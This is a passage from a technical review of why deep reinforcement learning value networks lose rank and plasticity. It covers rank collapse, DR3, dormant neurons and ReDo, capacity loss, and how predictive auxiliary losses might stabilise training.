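Both the rank and its correlation with return depended on the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative input, while tanh maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. Across 256 settings on the games Asterix and Gravitar, rank and return were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final srank by about 67 on average but did not reliably improve the agent. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input, called a dead unit, adds nothing to the rank, so the rank cannot exceed the number of remaining units.

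Gulcehre and colleagues also found that a single measurement of rank is hard to interpret, because rank goes through up to three phases in offline ReLU networks:

1. In the first few updates it drops sharply, sometimes to a single digit. The agent learns simple behaviour, and the drop does no visible harm.
2. It then rises and levels off as the agent learns more complex behaviour and its return improves.
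3. If training continues for long enough, rank may fall again, often together with the return. Many units are dead by this point.

A low rank can therefore mean that the agent has barely started to learn or that it has trained for too long. After 20 million updates, rank was low both in networks with low learning rates, which had barely started to learn, and in networks with high learning rates, which had trained for too long.

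*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction between early and late losses of rank in online learning. Its SAC critics had 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation, and it used a slightly different definition of rank. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, critics lost much of their rank when learning began, but the agents' returns kept rising through 60,000 steps, even at a replay ratio of 16. On two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, a later fall in rank came with rapidly growing values. At 15,000 steps, this later fall predicted which runs would diverge about as well as value growth did. The early loss may eventually become harmful, since one HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps ended with less than half its best return.

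Several of Gulcehre and colleagues' other experiments separated rank from return:

- **Imitation:** A network trained by supervised learning to copy the recorded actions kept a much higher rank than offline DQN, but DQN earned higher returns. DQN also coped better when the researchers shifted or rescaled the screen.
- **An auxiliary loss:** CURL trains the features of a screen to match those of a randomly altered copy. With a large weight it prevented rank collapse but lowered returns, and with a moderate weight it changed neither very much.
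- **A frozen teacher:** After 50 million frames, the researchers copied an online agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's games. When they used Monte Carlo returns as targets, the copy's rank went up but its return still went down.

These results rule out rank as a general measure of how good a value network is, but an extreme collapse could still be harmful. Gulcehre and colleagues agree that performance is poor when rank is severely low. At a rank of 1, every Q-value is roughly a multiple of the same number.

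Bootstrapping may not be the whole cause. The imitation network has no bootstrapped targets, but its rank also collapsed when the learning rate was high enough. Offline DQN's rank collapsed at lower learning rates, so bootstrapping seems to make a network more vulnerable to a collapse that a high learning rate can cause even without it.

### Feature co-adaptation and DR3

Even a high-rank network can have features that make TD learning unstable. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied how the features of each state–action pair relate to those of the next, rather than the rank of the whole feature matrix. They measured the dot product φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′), which is large when the two feature vectors have large magnitudes and point in similar directions. They called its growth during training feature co-adaptation.

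A large dot product is risky because an update to one value then moves its own target in the same direction. For a linear model, Kumar and colleagues prove that TD learning will not converge if

Σ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ φ(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The two-state example from the first section satisfies this condition. Its features are 1 and 2, and training updates only the first state, so the left side is 1 × 2 = 2. With γ = 0.9, the right side is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The condition holds for any discount factor of 0.5 or more, and 0.5 is also where the weight stops shrinking.

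To find out when co-adaptation arises, Kumar and colleagues trained networks on a small fixed dataset from two Atari games and varied only the targets. With Monte Carlo returns, the dot products stayed low. With Q-learning, they kept growing even after the average Q-value had settled, so diverging values did not explain the growth. They also compared two ways of evaluating the policy that had produced the data. The dot products stayed almost flat with offline SARSA, which bootstraps from the next action recorded in the dataset, but grew with a method that bootstraps from an average over the actions the policy might have taken.

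Both methods bootstrap and aim at the same values, so bootstrapping alone was not enough to cause co-adaptation. The second method, however, uses actions that may never appear in the data at that state. If an action never appears there, no update directly corrects its value, just as none corrected the second state in the two-state example. This narrows the conclusion of the earlier rank experiments without contradicting it, because their bootstrapped targets also used actions chosen by a policy instead of the recorded ones. But the offline SARSA comparison tracked dot products, so it does not show whether the features would also have kept their rank.

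The explanation in *DR3* starts from the noise in gradient descent. A network with far more parameters than data points can fit the same targets with many different weights. Noise keeps moving it among these solutions, and it settles only where a further quantity, the implicit regulariser, is stationary. In simplified form, and for the output layer alone, this quantity is

Σ [ φ(s, a) · φ(s, a) − γ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) ]

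Supervised learning has only the first term, which favours small feature values. TD learning adds the second, which favours large dot products between the features of the current and next pairs. Suppose the current pair has a single feature of 1, the next pair has a feature of 10, and γ = 0.99. The sum is 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, and it keeps falling as the next pair's feature grows. If the next pair also appears in the data as a current pair, it adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the sum, and increasing its feature no longer lowers the total. Recorded next actions are therefore safer, because they form pairs that also appear in the data as current pairs.

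The derivation covers only fixed datasets, and it assumes that the network fits every transition exactly and that the noise has a particular form that nobody can check in a real network. Its main prediction still held in one direct test. When Kumar and colleagues started offline training from a well-performing network with small dot products, the dot products rose and the returns fell immediately, although the training loss stayed small.

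The remedy, also called DR3, adds the unwanted dot products to the loss as a penalty:

loss = offline loss + c₀ Σ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′)

On 17 Atari games, Kumar and colleagues averaged each agent's score over all of training, so an agent that learned and then declined would score badly. With 5% of the recorded data, the DR3 penalty raised CQL's interquartile mean (IQM) score from 78.1 to 105.7. It raised the IQM of REM, an offline method that trains several Q-value estimates on shared features, from 25.9 to 60.2. DR3 slowed the decline but did not stop it. When CQL started from a good network on Asterix, its score fell from 5,000 to about 4,300 with DR3, compared with about 2,000 without it.

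DR3 also beat the singular-value penalty. It improved CQL by 31.5%, compared with 14.1% for the singular-value penalty, although the 14.1% comes from the earlier study and not from a new run. Rank usually stopped collapsing under DR3, even though DR3 contains no term for rank. REM was an exception. It already had high rank and strongly co-adapted features, and DR3 lowered its rank while raising its score. In that case, the co-adaptation between successive features mattered more than rank.

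Updating the target network less often did not reliably reduce the dot products. In a gridworld, copying the weights every 10 updates instead of every 5 reduced them, but much longer intervals increased them again.

### Training length, replay ratio and network size

The evidence for implicit under-parameterisation mostly concerns the amount of training. In their 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of updates, the replay ratio, the size of the dataset and the algorithm, but did not compare networks that differed only in size. Every Atari network had 512 hidden units, and the standard gridworld network had two layers of 64. One appendix uses a much wider linear network in the gridworld, with one feature for every state–action pair, and its rank fell in a similar way. But that network also had a different architecture, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of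 size. The study shows that a given network uses less of its capacity as training goes on.

The theory suggests some links between rank loss and network size. Depth speeds up the separation of singular values in the linear model, and the *DR3* analysis applies only to networks with many more parameters than data points. But neither result shows how much more rank a network would lose if it were twice as wide.

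In an appendix, Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2, 8 and 16 layers on three very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole. Rank fell to a minimal value at every depth, but the deeper networks scored worse, so the final rank cannot by itself explain the difference in scores. Tasks this simple may also need very few features.

In Bu and colleagues' Walker2d experiments at a replay ratio of 16, all 10 runs with 2,048 units per layer diverged within 30,000 steps, while none of the 24 runs with 256 units diverged within 40,000. The larger networks also used a batch size of 2,048 instead of 256, so width may not be the only cause. The comparison covers only divergence, so it does not show whether the wider critics lost more rank.

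Even if they did, TD learning would not necessarily be the cause of the lost rank. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracked a related measure of effective rank in image classifiers. It fell sharply during training, and faster and further in wider or deeper networks. The study treats this compression as a reason why large classifiers generalise well. Low rank in a large value network would therefore suggest that bootstrapping was the cause only if the network lost more rank than a classifier of the same size.

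## Do dormant neurons explain why larger networks fail to help?

Unused capacity can show up in single neurons as well as in the falling rank of a whole layer. A neuron that outputs almost nothing for any input adds almost nothing to the predicted values, and a network with many such neurons behaves like a smaller one. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the number of these dormant neurons grows during TD learning. But the share of dormant neurons hardly changed when they widened DQN, so a greater share in larger networks probably doesn't explain why extra size helps so little.

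### The dormancy score

The dormancy score compares a neuron's average activation with the average for its layer. For neuron i in a layer of H neurons, it is

s_i = average of |h_i(x)| ÷ [ (1/H) Σ_k average of |h_k(x)| ]

where h_i(x) is the neuron's output for input x, and each average runs over a batch of inputs. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is no higher than a chosen threshold τ.

The reported share of dormant neurons depends on the threshold τ. Suppose the five neurons in a layer have mean activations of 2.45, 1.5, 1.0, 0.05 and 0. The layer's average is 1.0, so their scores are the same five numbers. With τ = 0, only the last neuron is dormant. Raising τ to 0.1 makes the fourth dormant too, which increases the dormant share from 20% to 40%.

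By this formula, the scores in a layer always average 1, so here they sum to 5. The paper's text gives their sum as 1, which cannot be right for the thresholds it uses. In a layer of 512 neurons, scores that summed to 1 would average about 0.002, and nearly every neuron would count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

### Changing targets and the growth of dormancy

Sokar and colleagues first counted dormant neurons in DQN, with τ = 0 and five runs per game, and found that their share rose steadily during training. The share also rose in the actor and critic of SAC, trained on simulated robots, and in DrQ(ε), an Atari agent designed to learn from little data.

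One experiment tested whether changing targets make neurons go dormant by training an image classifier on 10,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With fixed labels, the share of dormant neurons fell over 100 passes through the data. When the labels were reshuffled every 20 passes, the share rose, with a jump at each reshuffle.

In online reinforcement learning, both the data and the targets change. To separate these effects, the researchers trained DQN offline on a fixed dataset. Dormancy still rose, but it fell when they replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones. Changing targets seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing data.

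Bootstrapping is one source of changing targets, but neurons also went dormant when labels were reshuffled, which involves no bootstrapping. In Kumar and colleagues' rank experiments, however, features kept their rank when the targets were the exact values of a changing policy. Dormancy and rank loss may therefore have partly different causes, although reshuffling labels is a harsher test than changing the policy.

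Higher replay ratios produced more dormant neurons, and the highest ratios also lowered scores. The learning rate accounted for part of this. At a replay ratio of 1, four times DQN's default, dividing the learning rate by four reduced dormancy and raised scores, though many neurons still went dormant.

Most neurons that became dormant stayed dormant. If a ReLU neuron's input is negative for every state, its output and gradient are zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. It can recover only if earlier layers change what it receives. Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of a negative signal through, reduced dormancy only slightly, so ReLU's zero gradient is not the whole explanation.

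Removing dormant neurons during training did not lower the agent's score, so they were contributing nothing useful. However, this test cannot show how well the agent would have done if the neurons had stayed active.

The last experiment tested whether a network with many dormant neurons can still learn. Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on the game Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1. They then trained this network and a newly initialised one to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. The new network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant neurons. Both had the same targets, so the old network had lost plasticity. But 40 million frames of training also change other properties of a network, including the size of its weights, so the comparison does not show that dormancy caused the loss.

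### Recycling dormant neurons with ReDo

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), runs alongside ordinary training. In the Atari experiments it works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 steps, compute each neuron's score on a batch of 64 transitions.
2. Give every neuron with a score of τ or less new incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
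3. Set that neuron's outgoing weights to 0.
4. Resume training with the usual TD loss.

A recycled neuron's outgoing weights are zero, so at first it adds nothing to the network's output. It can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the neuron's activation, which is no longer zero. With τ = 0, recycling leaves the output on that batch unchanged. In the five-neuron layer, τ = 0.1 would also recycle the neuron with a score of 0.05, which would shift the output slightly. Random outgoing weights performed worse than zeros, and recycling randomly chosen or highly active neurons made performance collapse.

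On 17 Atari games, DQN's scores collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2. ReDo prevented this collapse, and the agent benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also helped with three-step returns or a different encoder. In one comparison, all agents received the same number of updates, so those with higher replay ratios saw fewer frames. ReDo scored about as well at a replay ratio of 1 as at 0.25, with a quarter of the experience.

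Sokar and colleagues compared ReDo with two simpler remedies. Periodic resets give new random weights to a whole layer near the output, and weight decay continually shrinks all the weights. On Atari at a replay ratio of 1, resets and weight decay performed about equally well, and ReDo beat both. With SAC on simulated robots, resets and weight decay usually lowered the return, while ReDo did not change it.

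The researchers suggest that SAC's networks already had more capacity than these tasks required. When they shrank the networks on the Ant task, ReDo raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472 at half width and from 2,016 to 2,115 at quarter width. Both differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty, so they only weakly support this explanation. ReDo also had a modest effect on the features in Demon Attack, the one game where they measured it, raising the effective rank from 449 to 471 out of a possible 512.

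### The width test

Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of every layer in DQN, at a replay ratio of 1, to see whether a larger network would solve the problem. The wider networks scored slightly better than the default, but still far below a default-width network with ReDo. The share of dormant neurons was similar at all three widths.

If the share of dormant neurons stays constant, a wider network has more dormant neurons but also more active ones. With 30% dormant, a layer of 512 neurons has about 358 active ones, and a layer of 2,048 has about 1,434. The larger network would still have four times as many active neurons, so dormancy alone cannot explain why the score barely rose. The active neurons may have duplicated one another, or the training settings may not have suited the larger size.

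ReDo's scores did improve with width, which suggests that dormancy, or something else ReDo corrects, limits how much a network gains from size. The width test shows that DQN leaves capacity unused at every width, but it doesn't show that wider networks leave a larger share unused. Sokar and colleagues had reason to expect that share to fall as width increased, because earlier work on supervised learning found that gradients from different examples conflict less in wider networks.

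Later papers sometimes cite the study for a stronger claim. For example, *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) includes it among its evidence that under-used parameters make networks hard to scale in deep reinforcement learning. The width test provides limited support for that claim because it covers one algorithm trained for 10 million frames and does not vary depth.

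The small gain from width also differs from the result of Obando-Ceron and colleagues, whose DQN got worse as it grew. They widened only the layer after the encoder, whereas Sokar and colleagues also widened the encoder and made four times as many updates per step. Either change could have contributed to the discrepancy.

### Capacity loss and the primacy bias

Two earlier studies described a similar decline without counting dormant neurons. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, defined a network's capacity by how well it can fit new targets. They trained the network from its current weights on a randomly chosen function for a fixed number of steps, then measured the remaining error. If the error is higher at later checkpoints, the network has lost capacity. Capacity in this sense depends on the current values of the weights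 as well as their number.

In the first experiment, networks learned to fit a sequence of 30 target functions on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The targets were unrelated to the digits. Error on new targets rose over the sequence, most of all in the smaller networks, but networks with around a million parameters got better at fitting new targets. In this test, therefore, extra size protected against capacity loss.

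The researchers then trained checkpoints from DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN (a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns) on random targets for 50,000 steps. Later checkpoints ended with modestly higher errors on average than earlier ones in most Atari games.

To counter the loss, they proposed InFeR, an auxiliary loss that adds several output heads to the backbone and ties them to their initial outputs. For an input x, the loss is

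Σ_i [ g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀) ]²

where g_i is the output of head i, θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the weights at the start of training, and β is a scaling constant. The heads can match these targets only if the features still contain the information that the initial outputs carried. InFeR helped Rainbow most in games where it had scored well below human level. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, a Double DQN agent that had never scored began to earn rewards.

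InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the slowdown and sometimes reversed it, perhaps because the wider layer had room for both the old features and the new ones. Simply giving the output layer a set of fixed random features did not improve Rainbow, so InFeR seems to work by changing how the shared layers learn.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that agents overfit to their earliest experience and then learn poorly from later data. In an extreme test, they let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions, trained it on those transitions for 100,000 updates and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

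In another experiment, a SAC agent with nine updates per step performed poorly on a simulated four-legged robot. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to an agent with new random weights, the new agent learned quickly. The first agent had collected enough useful experience but could not learn from it.

They therefore reset part or all of the network at intervals and kept the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 interactions each, resets raised the IQM human-normalised score of SPR, an agent designed for such limited data, from 0.38 to 0.478. Resets helped most at high replay ratios, more than doubling SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They also helped some runs recover after their values had diverged.

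Overfitting and dormancy are competing explanations for why high replay ratios do harm. Nikishin and colleagues did not measure dormancy, and new weights should help under both explanations. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, notes that researchers have since moved from the overfitting explanation towards measurable ones, such as dead neurons, growing weights and falling feature rank. Both explanations concern what happens as the number of updates grows, so neither implies that larger networks should suffer more.

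### Measuring gradients instead of activations

Low activation is a less reliable sign of a useless neuron in newer architectures. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. Skip connections add up the outputs of several branches, so the combined activation does not show what each branch contributes. With activation functions other than ReLU, a neuron with an output near zero may still be learning. With layer normalisation, each neuron's signal depends on the rest of the layer.

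Their alternative, GraMa, replaces activations with gradients:

G_i = average size of ∂L/∂h_i ÷ layer's average of the same quantity

Here L is the loss, so G_i is high if a small change in neuron i's output would change the loss a lot. ReDo with τ = 0.1 would recycle a neuron with an activation score of 0.05 and a gradient score of 1.8, although it is still receiving a strong learning signal. It would keep a neuron with an activation score of 1.2 and a gradient score of 0.005, although that neuron has almost stopped learning. ReGraMa recycles neurons the same way as ReDo but chooses them by their gradient scores.

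In ordinary ReLU networks, activation and gradient scores largely agree, because a neuron that never activates also passes back no gradient. They disagreed in BRO-net, an architecture with skip connections and layer normalisation. On a task with a simulated walking dog, ReDo, which selects neurons by activation, missed many with low gradients and recycled many with high ones. Removing neurons with low gradient scores did little harm, and less than removing those with low activation scores. The pruning result from plain DQN therefore doesn't carry over to every architecture.

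Liu and colleagues also made BRO-net deeper. Across four tasks, ReGraMa continued to improve returns as depth increased, while ReDo helped only marginally and lowered performance at twice the default depth. This suggests that deeper networks have neurons worth recycling, but that activations are a poor way to identify them.

A low gradient score is also ambiguous, since a neuron may receive little gradient because it already works well. According to *PRIME* (2026), ReSiN combines the two signals by resetting only "silent" neurons, which have both low activations and low gradients. For teams of agents that learn together, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that ReDo worked better when it chose neurons by stagnation instead of dormancy.

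### Cause or symptom?

Some evidence suggests that dormancy itself impairs learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) observed that networks accumulated dead units as they lost plasticity, and that methods that kept units alive greatly reduced the plasticity loss. It concluded that dead units are one cause of that loss. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passed the same data through two networks and found much weaker gradients in the one with many dormant neurons.

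Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, tested the causal claim more broadly. They trained 128 DQN agents on small problems built from image datasets. Every 5,000 steps, they copied each agent's network, trained the copy on new random targets for 2,000 steps and recorded the error. They compared this measure of plasticity with the number of inactive units, the rank of the features, and the size and rank of the weights. Each of these correlated with higher plasticity in some problems and lower in others. Networks often lost plasticity without having any inactive units.

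The researchers argue that a real cause should correlate consistently with plasticity. That test rules out dormancy as the only cause, but not as one of several. If weight growth damages some networks and dead neurons damage others, neither will correlate with plasticity in all of them. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies several separate mechanisms, and *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) finds that no earlier explanation held in all of its test problems.

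Weight growth can stop a network from learning even when every neuron is active. In a network with normalisation, multiplying the weights by a constant may leave the output unchanged but divide the gradient by that constant. *SingularClip* (2026) therefore describes an effective learning rate of α/‖θ‖, where α is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If training doubles the size of the weights, the effective learning rate halves.

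The optimiser can also cause dormancy. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and the first average usually adapts faster. If a gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1 when the targets change, Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 bring the averages to about 0.109 and 0.0011. The next step is then 0.109/√0.0011, or about 3.3 times its normal size, and if the gradient stays at 1, the step grows to about 6.5 times normal after ten steps. In a test with reshuffled labels, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that Adam with default settings diverged and left most of the ReLU units dead. They avoided this by making the average of squares adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator, so that a jump in the gradient no longer produced such a large step. Dormancy can also occur without Adam, as it did in Sokar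 and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues also found that wider networks lost less plasticity, although even the largest network that fitted on one graphics processor lost some. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that such problems intensify with size, but the study's width experiment is evidence against this.

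Ma and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence for that claim. They compared SimBa networks of about 4.5 million and 109 million parameters on difficult simulated-robot tasks. Late in training, dormancy rose and gradients collapsed in the large critics but not in the small ones. SimBa's layer normalisation and skip connections make activation-based dormancy scores hard to interpret, but the falling gradients point to the same problem. Resets also greatly improved the large networks, as they should if those networks had lost plasticity.

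Even so, more dormancy did not always mean lower returns. When Ma and colleagues trained agents from camera images, a critic four times as wide had a large fraction of inactive neurons, yet returns rose gradually with width.

The link between network size and dormancy is clearest for depth. In the PQN experiments on Atari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that the deeper networks, whose returns and gradients collapsed, also had more dormant neurons and lower feature rank. Their skip connections and new optimiser restored the returns without recycling any neurons. This suggests that dormancy in deep networks is largely a symptom of poor gradient flow. It may still make the problem worse, because an inactive ReLU neuron passes no gradient back to earlier layers.

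## How could a predictive loss steady a value network?

An auxiliary loss is a training objective added to the main one to shape a network's features. A predictive loss is an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict what the environment does next, such as the next screen of a game or the next reward. Researchers have several reasons to expect such a loss to counter falling rank and dormant neurons, but only some of these reasons imply that it should help large networks more than small ones.

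### One backbone, several heads

In joint training, a shared backbone turns each observation into features, and separate output heads use them. One head estimates Q-values and the others predict the environment. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

L = L_TD + β L_pred

where β is a positive number. Each head learns only from its own loss, but the backbone receives both gradients, with the predictive one multiplied by β. Suppose that for one backbone weight the TD gradient is 3 and the predictive gradient is −10. With β = 0.1 the total is 2, so the weight moves the same way as under TD learning alone, but a third less far. With β = 0.5 the total is −2, and the weight moves the other way.

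Designers can also train the backbone on prediction alone and freeze it while the Q-value head learns. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with joint training on 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent sees only a small part of a grid world and earns a reward only for finishing. Jointly trained agents learned at least as fast, and clearly faster when the network predicted its own next features. The backbone therefore seems to benefit from TD gradients, even if they also cause some of its problems.

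After training, the agent can choose actions from its Q-values and ignore the predictive heads. If it instead uses those heads to search over imagined futures, it is planning, and a higher score may come from the search rather than from better features. A world-model loss is a predictive loss that trains a model that could support such a search.

### What the network can predict

| Target | Source of the label | Can constant features fit it? |
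|---|---|---|
| Next observation | Environment | Only if it is the same from every state |
| Reward | Environment | Only if it is the same in every state |
| End of the episode | Environment | Only if it is equally likely in every state |
| Next features | The network itself | Yes, always |

Reward prediction is closest to the agent's real task, but when rewards are rare, nearly every label is zero. Episode endings provide a signal even in a game with no rewards along the way, so *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains the agent to predict how close it is to the end of the episode.

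The next observation contains far more information, although much of it may not matter for choosing actions. A network can also predict the change from one observation to the next. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange et al., 2023) compares these targets and includes inverse dynamics, in which the network receives two successive observations and infers the action taken between them. Inverse dynamics is an auxiliary loss but not a predictive one, because the network is given the next observation.

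Latent self-prediction replaces the next observation with the network's own features of the next state. The usual loss is

L_pred = ‖ f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′) ‖²

where φ is the backbone and f is a small network that predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so its features can leave out details that don't help to predict later features.

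Ni and colleagues rank these options by how much information the features must contain. Features that can predict the next observation and reward can also predict the next features and reward, and features that can do the latter contain enough information to represent the optimal Q-values. The reverse need not hold. They also prove that a reward head is unnecessary when self-prediction is perfect and the Q-values are exactly right, because the reward then equals Q(s, a) minus γ times the best next Q-value. Early in training the Q-values are wrong, so a reward head may still help.

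### Collapse in latent self-prediction

If the backbone produces the same features for every state, the next features are trivial to predict, so the predictive loss is 0 even though the features contain no information about the state. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this collapse as a key challenge for self-prediction. TD learning also builds its targets from the network's own outputs, but each target includes a real reward, so a constant value fits only if the reward never varies.

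Suppose the network predicts 3 for a feature whose next value is 4, which gives a squared error of 1. If gradients flow through both the prediction and the target, training can reduce the error by shrinking all the features. Halving them gives 1.5 and 2, and the error drops to 0.25. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the target as a constant during the update, as TD learning does. With the target fixed at 4, lowering the prediction to 1.5 raises the error to 6.25. Many agents also compute the target with a target encoder, a delayed copy of the backbone that plays the same role as the target network in TD learning.

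The constant solution still exists with a stop-gradient, so it is not obvious why training avoids it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, found an explanation in a simplified setting. Let Φ be the feature matrix with one row for every state, and P the matrix that predicts the next row from the current one. Before each small change to Φ, training finds the best possible P. The remaining errors are then uncorrelated with every feature, as in any least-squares fit. The update to Φ is a combination of these errors, so it is at right angles to the existing columns of Φ. If Φ̇ is the rate of change of Φ, this means

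ΦᵀΦ̇ = 0, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant

The matrix ΦᵀΦ determines the length of each feature column and the angles between columns. Training can rotate the columns together, but it cannot shrink them or merge two that started out different. The singular values of Φ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, so srank stays constant too.

The proof assumes a linear model, a fixed policy and infinitely small steps, and it leaves out rewards and the TD loss. Tang and colleagues checked it on 100 random problems with two features. The features began to align when gradients flowed through the target or when noise made the predictor worse than optimal. With ordinary step sizes, they partly collapsed even when the other conditions held. How self-prediction interacts with TD learning remained open, and Ni and colleagues did not prove that the joint loss converges.

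Their experiments show the same pattern in deep networks trained with both losses. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, the backbone's 50 features started at full rank. When gradients flowed through the targets, rank fell, especially on tasks with larger observations, and returns were lower. Stop-gradients reduced both problems. Self-prediction with a stop-gradient and a target encoder greatly improved TD3, an actor-critic method, on most of these tasks without planning.

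On MiniGrid, the delay in the target encoder also mattered. Rank held steady with a target encoder but fell both with a stop-gradient alone and with no auxiliary loss. The theory treats the target encoder and the stop-gradient as equivalent, so it does not explain why their results differed.

### From UNREAL to rank loss

The best-known early agent of this kind addressed rare rewards, not instability. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built UNREAL by adding three tasks to A3C, an actor-critic agent:

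- **Reward prediction:** The network sees three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples contain a reward, however rare rewards are in the game.
- **Value replay:** The network repeats its ordinary value learning on recent experience.
- **Pixel control:** Extra heads learn Q-values for changing the picture as much as possible in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid.

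All three share the backbone with the main agent, and training minimises

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_Q + λ_RP L_RP

where each λ is the weight of one task and the sum covers the grid cells. Because the reward head never chooses actions, its unbalanced training data do not directly bias the agent's value estimates or policy.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D first-person game, UNREAL raised the mean human-normalised score from 54% to 87%. It reached A3C's best score about ten times faster on average and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

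Only reward prediction is a predictive loss, though. Pixel control is Q-learning with a different reward, so it trains the backbone on more bootstrapped targets. On three maze levels, learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them, which in turn worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than plain A3C. These results support auxiliary losses in general more than prediction in particular. Jaderberg and colleagues did not vary network size, so their results do not show whether the gains grow with it.

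Four years later, Kumar and colleagues connected auxiliary losses to falling rank. Their penalty on singular values kept the rank up, but the network still had to learn useful features from bootstrapped targets alone. They suggested that a loss like UNREAL's might help the network learn useful features and prevent under-parameterisation as a side effect, but they did not test this. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) later applied a similar idea to large transformers in their agent JOWA. Their paper, *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, describes the agent's world-model loss as a regulariser that stabilises TD learning.

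### Fixed targets

A predictive loss can use observations, rewards and episode endings as targets. These come from the data, so they don't change when the network's weights do. If moving targets damage the backbone, adding a loss with fixed targets might offset some of the damage. In earlier experiments, features kept their rank when the targets were Monte Carlo returns, and fewer neurons went dormant when the targets were fixed random numbers.

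However, those experiments replaced the moving targets. A predictive loss only adds fixed ones, so the Q-value head still learns from bootstrapped targets. In the two-state example from the first section, the features are fixed at 1 and 2, and the output weight w grows without limit. A predictive loss has no effect on w because w belongs to the Q-value head.

A predictive loss could help only by changing the features. If the two states had features (1, 0) and (0, 2), their values would depend on different output weights. Updating the first state would not change the second state's value, so the target would stop moving. The first state's value would settle, though it would be wrong until the second state was also updated.

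Latent self-prediction doesn't share this advantage, because its labels change with the backbone. A target encoder slows the change but doesn't stop it.

This argument implies a benefit that grows with network size only if moving targets harm larger networks more, since the labels are equally fixed for small and large networks. The reshuffled-label experiments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that moving targets do harm deeper networks more. One could test the argument by training networks of several sizes with two versions of the predictive loss, one with real labels and one with equally difficult labels that drift during training. If the benefit comes from fixed labels, the drifting version should lose most of it.

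### Denser supervision

A reward is a single number, often zero, whereas an 84 × 84 greyscale screen contains 7,056 numbers. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that predictive losses supply the dense supervision that TD learning lacks, and that this helps larger models use their extra capacity, though they say the mechanism is not yet fully understood.

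The TD update shows one way this could work. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse a model whose values are V = Φw, where w is the vector of output weights. TD learning changes the features at the rate

Φ̇ = α (R + γPΦw − Φw) wᵀ

where α is the learning rate, R lists the rewards and P now contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The expression in brackets is the list of TD errors. Each state's features move by its own error times w, so at any moment all the states move along the same line. A DQN has one such line per action, which is at most 18 on Atari. A head that predicts thousands of pixels can correct the features in many more directions, although neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another. If the agent never finds a reward, TD learning can also drive w to almost zero, and then the features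 stop changing.

To find out what happens with many heads, Lyle and Rowland let their number go to infinity and fixed their output weights at random values. If every head predicts the value function and there is no reward, the features at time t are

Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ₀

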